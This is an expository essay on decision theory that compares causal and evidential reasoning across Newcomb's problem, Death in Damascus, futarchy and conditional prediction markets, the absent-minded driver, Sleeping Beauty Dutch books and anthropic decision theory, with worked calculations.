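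Price (2011) points out that objective chance can raise a similar conflict. Imagine a fair coin on which people who bet on heads have nearly always won, for no reason anyone can find. Someone guided only by the chance would bet as if heads had probability 1/2, while someone guided by the record would use a higher probability. Price uses the parallel to argue for a modest subjectivism about causation.

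### Are the one-boxers doing something right?

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do it get rich. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the argument well. By stipulation, the chooser wants only money, and nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. If rationality is about achieving your goals in light of your beliefs, taking both boxes seems perverse.

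For the other side, the textbook gives the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The chooser knows this without looking at the signal, so she may as well follow the advice even if the friend doesn't exist. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, even though the chooser knows a fully informed adviser would tell her not to.

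Two-boxers add that the winners were lucky to be offered better options. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the expensive ticket won't make anyone rich. This comparison is weakened by the fact that EDT doesn't recommend buying the ticket either, since a traveller who knows her bank balance learns nothing about her wealth from her choice of seat. The chooser in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what is in the box, so her choice is evidence about its contents.

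In a more awkward case for EDT, an exercise in the textbook, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless she pays $100,000. If she saw them, she would take both boxes whatever they contained, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. Under EDT, refusing to pay is therefore worth about $11,000 and paying about $890,000, so she should pay to avoid free information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a partial reconciliation. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to become the kind of person who takes one box, if she can do so before the prediction, because her disposition then causes the million to be there. The ex ante best policy is to take one box. But he will still say that someone standing in front of the boxes does better by taking both. (Some philosophers think CDT can itself recommend one box, if the predictor works by simulating the chooser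 and she can't tell whether she is the simulation.)

### The smoking gene

Causal reasoning has much wider support in medical versions of the problem. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, as tobacco companies once suggested, but that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. In the textbook's example, a woman enjoys smoking a little and fears cancer a lot:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
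| Smokes | −9 | 1 |
| Doesn't smoke | −10 | 0 |

Her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. The conditional calculation gives 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 for smoking and 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 for abstaining. But smoking leaves her 1 better off whether or not she has the gene, and giving it up would not protect her from cancer.

An insurer that knows only whether she smokes should still use 80% or 20% to set her premium, because it wants to know how likely cancer is among people like her. She wants to know what smoking would do to her.

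Evidential decision theorists reply with the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a craving, she can notice the craving before she decides. Among people with equally strong cravings, smokers and abstainers get cancer at the same rate, so her choice gives her no further evidence about cancer and EDT permits smoking. The defence seems right for many realistic cases. It helps less if the gene influences the decision without producing anything she can notice, and it doesn't remove the conflict in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction tracks the choice itself.

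### Can she have a credence about her own choice?

The value of p didn't matter to CDT in Newcomb's problem, but it depends on what the chooser expects herself to do. If q is her credence that she will take one box, then

p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q).

Someone who is sure she will take both boxes is therefore 99% confident that the opaque one is empty.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent who is still deliberating shouldn't have credences about which option she will choose. Spohn held in 1977 that an adequate decision model contains no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. She calculates an option's expected utility by supposing that she takes it, so her credence that she will take it plays no part in the calculation. Levi thought such credences would undermine deliberation. If she is certain that she will choose rationally, and she can work out which option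 is rational, she must be certain that she won't take the others. But she can't regard an act as an option if she is certain she won't perform it, so she has nothing left to decide.

For another argument, suppose someone offers Alice a large bet, at terrible odds, that she will carry an umbrella today. She can accept and then carry the umbrella. Her willingness to bet shows what she would do for the money, but it doesn't reveal how likely she thought she was, before the offer, to carry the umbrella.

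James Joyce replied in 2002 that Levi's argument relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. The bet interferes with what it is supposed to measure, just as having £1,000 on a shot might make a snooker player miss. This makes the bet a poor measure, but it doesn't show that there is no belief to measure. Joyce also argued that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, which makes them seem much less paradoxical. Alan Hájek's 2016 paper "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" rejects the main arguments for Levi's and Spohn's view.

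The formula for p suggests a further difficulty for Spohn and Levi. If the chooser's credence in the million is 0.3 and she accepts the predictor's record, the laws of probability fix q at (0.3 − 0.01)/0.98, or about 0.296. She could leave q undefined only if she also had no credence about what is in the box, even though its contents are already settled.

### Death in Damascus

Credences about one's own acts do affect the choice in a case that Gibbard and Harper adapted from an old story. In the story, a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death follows an appointment book, which was written in advance using reliable predictions of where he will be. He will die if the book names the city he is in tomorrow, and otherwise he will live.

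Suppose the book is right 99% of the time, and let q now be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book says Aleppo is 0.01 + 0.98q. CDT compares his chances in the two cities with that credence held fixed:

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Chance of surviving if he went to Aleppo | Chance of surviving if he stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
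| 0.1 | 0.892 | 0.108 |

The more he leans towards Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa. His reasoning can settle only when q is 1/2, and *Death in Damascus*, an Alignment Forum article about the case, describes the causal agent as settling on an even mixture of the two cities. Under EDT, his chance of survival is 1% in either city, so he should choose the one he otherwise prefers.

At q = 1/2, CDT values each journey as if it gave him an even chance of survival, although 99% of people in his position die. This can affect what he will pay for a ticket that gives his family £10 if he survives. If he considers the ticket by itself, he should use his overall credence of 1% that he will survive, and pay no more than 10p. If he has to choose the city and the ticket together, CDT multiplies the £10 by 1/2, so he will pay up to £5. The facts and his credences are the same in both cases.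 A causal decision theorist could say that he should make the two decisions separately, but he may not be able to.

The Alignment Forum article also gives an updateless reply, based on how Death decides whom to warn. If a man is due to die in Damascus but would flee to Aleppo if told, Death can't truthfully warn him. His disposition to flee may therefore affect whether he has the conversation at all.

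### Prices that depend on a decision

Institutions can also confuse the two probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and betting markets are used to choose the policies. A company could use the same method to decide whether to replace its chief executive. It would open one market in its future share price if she goes and another in its price if she stays. Once the company decides, the exchange refunds all bets in the market for the option it rejected. Each market's price should then approximate the expected share price given that market's option, which is the kind of number EDT uses.

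A 2015 LessWrong post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, shows how conditional probabilities can mislead. In its example, traders know that the world is in one of seven equally likely states. A hostile dictator's survival affects both who wins an American election and whether a nuclear attack follows, but the winner has no effect on the attack. One candidate wins in three of these states and the other in four, and each group includes one state with an attack. The probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 given that the first candidate wins and 1/4 given that the second does, so market prices make the second look safer. But installing either candidate by fiat would leave the probability at 2/7.

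A confounder, or common cause, can also hide a real effect. Scott Alexander's column *Mantic Monday* gave this example in January 2026:

| | No oil discovery (75%) | Oil discovery (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth under the Democrat | 5% | 10% |
| Growth under the Republican | 2% | 7% |
| Chance that the Democrat wins | 50% | 10% |

Growth would be 3 points higher under the Democrat than under the Republican, whether or not oil is discovered. But a discovery would help the Republican win, so a Republican victory is evidence of oil. Expected growth is therefore 5.31% given a Democratic win and 3.88% given a Republican win, an apparent gap of only 1.44 points. If oil added 12 points of growth instead of 5, the figures would be 5.75% and 6.5%, and following the market would mean choosing the wrong candidate.

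### Dynomight's coins

The blogger Dynomight made this objection in 2025 and called it futarchy's fundamental flaw. Observational studies have the same weakness. People with high vitamin D levels live longer, but they also tend to be richer and thinner, so the correlation doesn't show what a supplement would do.

Dynomight's best-known example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, and everyone thinks there is a 59% chance that it has two heads. Traders can buy contracts that pay $1 if a given coin lands heads. The organiser will toss the coin whose contract has the higher price when the markets close, and will refund bets on the other. A day before the close, he reveals whether coin B has two heads or two tails.

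If coin B turns out to have two heads, its price will rise and its contracts will pay $1. If it has two tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. A contract on B is therefore worth almost $1 before the reveal, although A is more likely to land heads. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the play-money prediction site Manifold, reports that the user Bolton Bailey ran this market and that traders soon pushed B to 90%.

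The newsletter still calls the example artificial and compares it to gerrymandering, which is a reason to draw electoral districts carefully but not to abandon elections. Real policies seldom come with exact odds or a promise to reveal the answer just before the vote. The prices in this market were also correct by the time it closed, because everyone then knew what coin B was.

Dynomight answered with a version in which the bias can last until the end. Each day the organiser has a 1 in 30 chance of closing the markets without warning and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing coin B. The two events are equally likely to come first. If B is the favourite when the markets close early, he tosses it and it lands heads 59% of the time. If the reveal comes first, he tosses B only if it has two heads. A contract on B is therefore worth

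(½ × 0.59 + ½ × 0.59) / (½ + ½ × 0.59) = $0.74.

B stays ahead of A, and an early close leads him to toss the worse coin.

### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He calls the problem decision selection bias and had been discussing it since 1999. His slides for a talk called *Conditional Markets* list it as a potential difficulty. He argues that it arises only when traders first set a price, new information then appears, and someone then uses that information to decide.

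To break the sequence, he advises the organisers to let people with the decision-makers' information trade, and to announce a decision just before they make it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, they should run a market before each possible moment, with "wait" as an option. In the second coin game, traders would then choose between A, B and waiting, and a bet on B would no longer profit from a later reveal.

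In another post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson constructs a case in which the bias makes a company keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but he finds that the bias rarely misleads in similar cases with other correlations. His examples can't settle how often the bias matters in practice, which is an empirical question.

Dynomight doubts that letting the market decide is enough, because the market's decision is itself evidence about the policy. A trader with a rough estimate of a policy's value should expect a high closing price mostly when other traders have found something good about it. She may then bid more than her own estimate, because she gets a refund if the price falls. But this reasoning fails for a trader whose own bid determines the decision, since she can't treat that bid as evidence that others know more than she does.

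The dispute matters to evidential decision theorists too. A board that uses EDT will condition on everything it knows. Once it knows whether there is oil, the conditional gap between the candidates is 3 points, but the market's price doesn't reflect that information. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong reply to Dynomight, notes that evidential and causal markets can disagree about everyday problems even though EDT and CDT agree about them.

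### Deciding at random

A random decision can't be evidence of oil, so a price that depends only on random decisions measures what the decision would cause. The LessWrong reply proposes cancelling 99.9% of markets and refunding the bets. In the remaining 0.1%, the organiser ignores the prices and picks an option at random. Traders can win or lose only in those cases, so they should bet on each option's causal effects. The organiser can then use the prices to make decisions in the other 99.9%.

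Bets must stand only in the cases decided at random. Suppose a coin toss decided 5% of the elections in the oil example, but bets stood in all of them. The apparent gap would rise only from 1.44 points to 1.52. If bets stood only when the coin decided, the gap would be the full 3 points. Hanson has suggested randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals a market would otherwise accept, since failing to make a good change does less harm than making a bad one. He thinks this would give good estimates for rejection, though the estimates for adoption might still be biased. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random. Judging from the oil example, it seems they would.

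Such schemes need large stakes to attract traders. A market that counts one time in a thousand needs a $10 million subsidy to offer the same expected reward as a $10,000 subsidy in a market that always counts. According to the LessWrong post, an insurer could cover this for little more than $10,000. A commenter suggests running 1,000 markets and picking one at random to count, which would remove the need for an insurer. Others worry about money tied up in bets that will almost certainly be void, and about manipulators who would usually get their money back.

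Randomising also means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse according to the forecasts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this inefficiency, but some of it may be unavoidable. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues that a decision market strictly rewards honest reports only if every option has some chance of being chosen. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) lists several related impossibility results for scoring advice that the decision-maker follows.

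Even when some decisions are made at random, the markets don't always lead to CDT's answer. The commenter imagines using the scheme to choose in Newcomb's problem, with one market in whether the chooser will find the million if she takes one box and another in whether she will find it if she takes both. If the predictor can't foresee her random choices, it fills the box according to her non-random ones. Both prices then fall to zero, and she takes both boxes. If it can foresee her random choices, the one-box price goes to 100% and the two-box price to zero, so she takes one box.

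### A market in tomorrow's price

*Mantic Monday* proposes a remedy that doesn't require random decisions. Organisers would add two markets to the two conditional ones, where people bet on what the conditional prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil. The Democrat's price will be 5% or 10%, so its expected value today is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% = 6.25%. The Republican's is 3.25%, and the difference is the true 3 points. Bets in the new markets pay out no matter who wins, so the election result can't distort them.

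The method would also work for Dynomight's first coin game, where coin B's expected final price is 59 cents. One Manifold user created derivative markets for the coins, and the main prices stayed as far apart as before. This is consistent with Alexander's proposal, under which the answer comes from the new markets and the old ones remain biased.

It fails if voters act on something that traders don't know the day before. In Alexander's example, the economy is improving, but the statistics don't show it until after the election. Each voter notices only her own good fortune, which makes her more likely to vote Republican. A Republican victory would then still be evidence of growth that the Republican didn't cause. Deliberate manipulation is a further problem for organisations that already use these markets. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, which is about cryptocurrency projects,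 describes ways for a proposer to raise the price conditional on approval without creating comparable value, and concludes that someone has to screen the proposals.

Hanson updated his post on 30 January 2026 to link to Alexander's idea, but didn't say whether he thought it worked. In the same post, he writes that theory can only partly answer the question, and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments to test ways of interpreting conditional prices.

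## Can a rule for belief be matched to a rule for choice?

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a thirder who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and a halfer who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) both bet at the odds that looked best on Sunday. So an agent may not need a separate probability for action. She could use her credence in an ordinary expected-utility calculation, as long as her rule for forming credences suits her rule for choosing. Game theorists found this idea three years before Elga's paper, in a puzzle about a forgetful driver.

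### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a driver planning her journey home from a bar. Leaving the motorway at the second junction gets her home, which is worth 4 to her. Leaving at the first takes her to a disastrous area, worth 0, and passing both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and at either one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

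She therefore can't plan to do different things at the two junctions. Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1, but she can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If she drives on with probability p at each junction, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p = 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

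Now suppose she has reached a junction. In 900 journeys on this plan, she would reach the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times, so her credence that she is at the first should be 900/1,500, or 3/5. This credence depends on the plan. If she drives on with probability p, it is 1/(1 + p), which is 1/2 if she always drives on and 1 if she always exits.

Suppose she reconsiders the whole plan, choosing a new p for this junction and any later one. From the first junction, the plan is worth 4p − 3p². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. With her credence held at 3/5, the total is

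3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

The original plan scores 1.6 on this measure, but p = 1/3 scores 1.8. She now wants to exit more often, although she has learned nothing since she left the bar, where she already knew she would reach a junction. If she adopts the new plan, her credence in being at the first junction should rise to 3/4, which makes p = 1/2 look best. She stops revising her plan only at p = 4/9, where she exits with probability 5/9. That plan is worth about 1.19 when judged from the bar, less than the 4/3 her original plan was worth.

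A driver who follows CDT avoids this. She assumes that what she does here won't change what she does at the other junction, where she will exit with probability 1/3 as planned. Her options are worth:

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Drive on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Since they are equal, she has no reason to depart from the plan. We can call a plan stable if an agent who expects to follow it never has a reason to depart from it.

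Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, consider this the correct analysis and deny that there is a paradox, because a driver at one junction can't control what she does at another. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, gives another reason for holding later behaviour fixed. An agent who changes her plan and then forgets the change will presumably carry on with the original. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), replying in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when she knows she will face identical circumstances at the next junction. This dispute is much like the one between CDT and EDT.

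### Generalised thirding and double halving

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines two rules for belief that apply to any problem of this kind. Both had appeared under other names in Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper.

Under generalised thirding, the agent's credence that she is in a certain position is

(expected number of times she is in that position) / (expected number of times she is in any position that looks like it).

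This gives the driver her 3/5 and gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads.

Under generalised double halving, the agent assigns credences to complete courses of events. She rules out those in which she is never in a position like her present one, and her credence in each of the others is

(its probability beforehand) / (probability beforehand that she is ever in such a position).

Beauty is certain to wake, so her credence in heads remains 1/2. The driver is certain to reach a junction, so her credences also stay as they were at the bar: 1/3 that she exits at the first junction, 2/9 that she gets home and 4/9 that she reaches the motel. If she divides her credence in each of the two longer journeys equally between the first and second junctions, her credence that she is at the first is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 2/3.

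Generalised thirding goes with CDT, and generalised double halving with EDT. For the driver, the four possible pairs give the following stable plans:

| Rule for belief | Rule for choice | Probability of exiting | Value judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised thirding | CDT | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Generalised double halving | EDT | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Generalised double halving | CDT | 0.26 | 1.32 |
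| Generalised thirding | EDT | 0.47 | 1.28 |

In the last row, the driver assumes she made the same choice at any earlier junction, so her credence changes with each plan she considers. That is why she exits less often than the driver who holds her credence fixed while reconsidering.

### Why the best plan is stable

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2022 that any plan with the highest ex ante value is stable for an agent who combines EDT with generalised double halving. They also proved that any plan stable for this agent is stable for one who combines CDT with generalised thirding. Tewolde and colleagues restate this general result. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that the best plan is stable for the CDT agent.

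The first part follows almost directly from the definitions. What the agent does in a certain kind of position can't affect whether she gets into one, so double halving divides by the same number whichever option she considers. She therefore ranks her options as she would have ranked, in advance, complete plans that differ only in what she does in that kind of position. If she now prefers an option to the one in her original plan, she would also have preferred the plan with that option in advance.

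The argument for CDT starts with the best plan and supposes that the driver raises her probability of exiting by a tiny amount at both junctions. The change will hardly ever affect her action twice on the same journey, so its effect on the plan's value is almost exactly the sum of its effects at each junction, weighted by how often she gets there. Those weights are proportional to a thirder's credences, and CDT measures the separate effects. So if CDT favoured exiting, a slightly higher probability of exiting would improve the plan, and the plan couldn't have been the best.

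This argument compares the plan only with nearby plans, so a stable plan need not be the best. Suppose that at any junction the driver can accept 1.5 to end her journey. If she expects to refuse and follow her old plan, exiting and driving on are each still worth 1.6 to a thirder who follows CDT, so she refuses. But a plan to accept would guarantee her 1.5, more than the 4/3 she can expect from refusing. The 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it is an average over junctions, which counts longer journeys twice, and longer journeys pay more. An evidential decision theorist who uses double halving compares 1.5 with 4/3 and accepts.

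She can also get stuck if she needs to change two kinds of choice together. In a game from Tewolde and colleagues, a player earns 1 for choosing Right and then Y, and 5 for choosing Left, then Right, then X. She can't tell her first choice between Left and Right from her second, but she can recognise the choice between X and Y. Always choosing Right and then Y earns her 1. Choosing Left some of the time lowers her average if she still always chooses Y, and choosing X earns her nothing if she still always chooses Right. But if she chose Left and Right with equal probability and always chose X, she would earn 5/4 on average.

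Stable plans can still be useful because the best plan may be hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. An agent can look for a plan stable under CDT and thirding by repeatedly making small improvements, though this may also be slow in the worst case. Tewolde and colleagues have AI systems in mind, such as a driving assistant that isn't allowed to store information about the driver. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the work to several players, where an EDT equilibrium may not exist and deciding whether one does is also hard.

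### A Dutch book in coloured rooms

The result for EDT depends on how Tewolde and colleagues define EDT. In their version, an agent's choice is evidence only about what she does in positions she can't tell apart from her current one. Without that restriction, EDT can lead an agent to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, as Conitzer (2015) shows in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*.

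Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual loss of memory. One fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. Another determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. If she wakes in a white room, there are three possibilities:

- It is Monday, and Tuesday's room will be grey.
- It is Monday, and Tuesday's room will be black.
- It is Tuesday, and Monday's room was black.

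Halfers and thirders should agree that these are equally likely, since she wakes twice however the coins land and sees white only once in each case. Her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" is therefore 2/3. By symmetry, it is also 2/3 if she wakes in a black room.

Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins 22 if the second coin lands "grey" and loses 20 otherwise. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet that wins 9 if the coin landed "opposite" and loses 24 otherwise.

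| Second coin | First bet | Bets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

The first bet is favourable at even odds, so she takes it whichever decision theory she follows. If she follows CDT, she values the waking bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses. If she follows EDT, accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one, because the two situations differ only in colour. She then values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts and loses 2 for certain.

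According to Conitzer, halfers who follow EDT usually make two mistakes that cancel out. They count a bet once for every waking at which they would make it, but they don't give more credence to outcomes with more wakings. In the coloured rooms, Beauty still counts the bet twice, but her credence in "opposite" is already 2/3, so nothing offsets the double counting. She also considers a biased sample of black rooms, because seeing white rules out the case in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, the only case in which accepting in a black room would lose money.

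Beauty could avoid the loss by treating her choices in white rooms as irrelevant to her choices in black ones. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should also expect her to be kind to people on her right. The scheme still works if Beauty is only 99% sure she would choose the same way in both rooms. It also works without memory loss, against two people who think alike and share a bank account. An evidential decision theorist can avoid the loss by choosing her whole plan in advance, since always accepting the waking bet has an expected value of −3. But then she is no longer acting on the credence she has when she wakes.

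### When profit doesn't track belief

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves a stronger guarantee for thirders who follow CDT. ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about oneself, including self-locating ones.) A thirder who follows CDT always maximises her ex ante expected payoff in additive problems, where each choice makes its own contribution to the total payoff and doesn't affect the number of later wakings or what the agent knows at them. Her credence in each waking is proportional to the probability of the coin-toss outcome that leads to it, which is also the waking's weight in the ex ante calculation. Because the choices don't interact, she maximises the expected total by maximising the expected contribution of each choice. Hitchcock's Dutch book showed that a halfer who follows CDT has no such guarantee.

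When choices interact, good results may be no evidence of whether a credence is correct. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings, which involves no coin, Beauty wakes three times without memory of the other wakings and presses Left or Right each time.

| Times she presses Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose she follows CDT and assumes she presses the same button at the other two wakings. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right now raises it from $0 to $100. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200. The theorem about stable plans still holds. If she can randomise, her best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which is worth about $221 and is stable, but always pressing Right is also stable.

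Conitzer then adds a biased coin that gives Beauty a 99% chance of playing the same game and a 1% chance of playing a simpler one, which pays $100 each time she presses Left. With accurate credences she still presses Right, for an expected payment of $99. If she reversed the probabilities and became 99% confident that she was in the simpler game, she would press Left, and her expected payment under the true probabilities would be $201. The reversed credence would earn her more, even though it is clearly incorrect.

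### Could you be the prediction?

CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while the best policy ex ante is to take one. Some philosophers and computer scientists have suggested keeping CDT and changing what the chooser believes about herself. If a perfect predictor works by simulating her, she may be the simulation. Suppose she gives this a credence of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. If she is the real chooser, taking one box costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

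Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this idea extends. If the predictor is only 75% accurate, the chooser can imagine that it tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads and simulates her on tails. This is structured like Sleeping Beauty, with one chooser on heads and two on tails. A thirder has credence 1/3 that she is the simulation, so she values taking one box at about $332,667 more than taking both.

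Other people's choices may depend on hers in more complicated ways. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. Theodora has to choose twice, with amnesia in between, and her choices count as cooperation only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

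1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. This model has six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is a simulation should be 6/7. If she follows CDT, her three stable plans are never to cooperate, to cooperate with probability about 0.36, and to cooperate with probability about 0.88. The third is the best plan, worth about 2.19, but the second is the worst of all her possible plans, worth about 1.68.

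An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence can be written as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities with no negative coefficients. If the dependence is continuous, meaning that small changes in her policy cause no sudden jumps, she can approximate it with ever more simulations, and the best plans in the approximate problems approach the best plans in the real one. If it is differentiable, so that it also has no kinks, she can use what Cooper and colleagues call generalised generalised thirding, which works like generalised thirding but gives more weight to positions where behaviour responds more strongly to small changes in her policy. With this rule, the best plan is always stable under CDT.

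The method fails if the dependence can be discontinuous, as with a predictor who rewards only people who choose each act with probability exactly 1/2. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems of this kind, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best plan stable under CDT. They call a theory reasonable if, under it, an agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of her that might exist, thinks her choice affects what the copy does, and gives no credence to being in a position that can't occur. The method also requires the actions at different times to be independent of one another once everyone's policies are fixed.

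A causal decision theorist might not want this result, because Cooper and colleagues define the best policy evidentially. If the predictor examined the chooser's DNA when she was born, CDT would recommend taking both boxes, even to someone planning her choice the day before. A similar difficulty would arise if the smoking gene counted as something that depends on the smoker's policy. The same method would have her give some credence to being the gene, and CDT would then recommend not smoking.

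### Is a credence chosen to fit still a belief?

The driver's credence of 3/5 is an ordinary belief about the world. It depends on her plan because the plan affects how often she reaches the second junction, and over many journeys 3/5 of the junctions she saw would be first ones. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that Savage's theory doesn't allow this dependence, since it requires states of the world to be independent of the agent's acts. The double halver's 2/3 also corresponds to a real frequency. If we picked one of her journeys at random, and then picked at random one of the junctions she reached on it, we would get the first junction two thirds of the time. Someone could adopt either rule for reasons unrelated to choice and later discover which decision theory it suits.

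Adopting a rule for belief because it suits a decision theory is harder to justify. A halfer who gave up EDT after reading about the coloured rooms would have to become a thirder, even though she had learned nothing about any coin. Conitzer's reversed probabilities also show that a credence can be profitable without being true. He suggests that a cleaner test would use a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and gets chocolate as soon as she chooses, so that her other wakings don't matter to her. Her choices would then reveal her credences, but he doubts that we could learn much from such a restricted case that we couldn't learn from direct arguments about probability.

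The credences that make CDT work in Newcomb's problem are the most doubtful. If the predictor runs simulations, there is a fact about whether the chooser is one of them. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction even when there is no simulation, arguing that anything certain to act as she does is in effect a copy of her. But their rule doesn't determine how confident she should be, because infinitely many sets of weights satisfy it.

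In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea may be drugged when she chooses, and her best plan is always to cooperate. One calculation in the paper gives her a credence of 1/3 that she is Dorothea and not Theodora, and another gives her 1/6. Cooperation is stable under both, and no fact about the twins would make one credence more accurate than the other. Such a number seems to be an action-guiding probability, not a degree of belief.

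## Should belief and action use separate probabilities?

Dorothea can assign a credence of 1/3 or 1/6 to being Dorothea and cooperate either way. If no fact settles which number is right, perhaps she doesn't need a credence about who she is. She could decide what to do from the ordinary probabilities in her problem and a clear account of what she wants.

### Pricing a coupon without a credence

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that probability is the wrong tool for cases like Sleeping Beauty because the usual reasons for having a credence don't single one out. Frequencies and calibration depend on whether we count wakings or experiments, and the Dutch book arguments for 1/3 rely on hidden assumptions about how much Beauty at one waking cares about herself at the other. In his view, the arguments that normally compel someone to have a credence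 no longer apply, so the problem is more than a gap between odds and credences.

He asks instead what Beauty cares about. Suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and on Sunday she works out the highest price x that she should pay. She will buy one coupon if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If she wants the largest total gain over her wakings, the plan is worth

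½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is zero at x = 2/3. If she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and wants the largest average gain, it is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

which is zero at x = 1/2. She ends up paying a thirder's price or a halfer's price for tails, but the only probability she has used is the coin's.

Averaging makes Beauty's top price depend, oddly, on people who gain nothing from the coupons. If she includes n such people in the average, her top price becomes (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n). This is 1/2 when n is 0, about 0.57 when n is 1 and about 0.65 when n is 10, and it approaches 2/3 as n grows. Halfers who reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers have a similar problem, since their credence depends on whom they include in the group. Armstrong finds the dependence less puzzling when it comes from whom Beauty cares about.

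Selfishness is ambiguous because it depends on whom Beauty counts as herself. In a version with no Sunday, the experimenters create either Beauty or an identical Snow White if the coin lands heads, and both if it lands tails. If Beauty cares only about her own body, a heads outcome in which only Snow White exists is worth nothing to her. The coupon is then worth ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x), and her top price is 2/3. If she counts whoever exists on heads as herself, the coupon is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x), and her top price is 1/2.

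These results assume that Beauty can commit on Sunday to what she will do on waking. Where no earlier Beauty exists to make that commitment, Armstrong assumes that a problem's origin doesn't matter if the choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. For selfish copies, he also assumes that only the joint decisions they could actually make are relevant, and he admits that a causal decision theorist could object to this.

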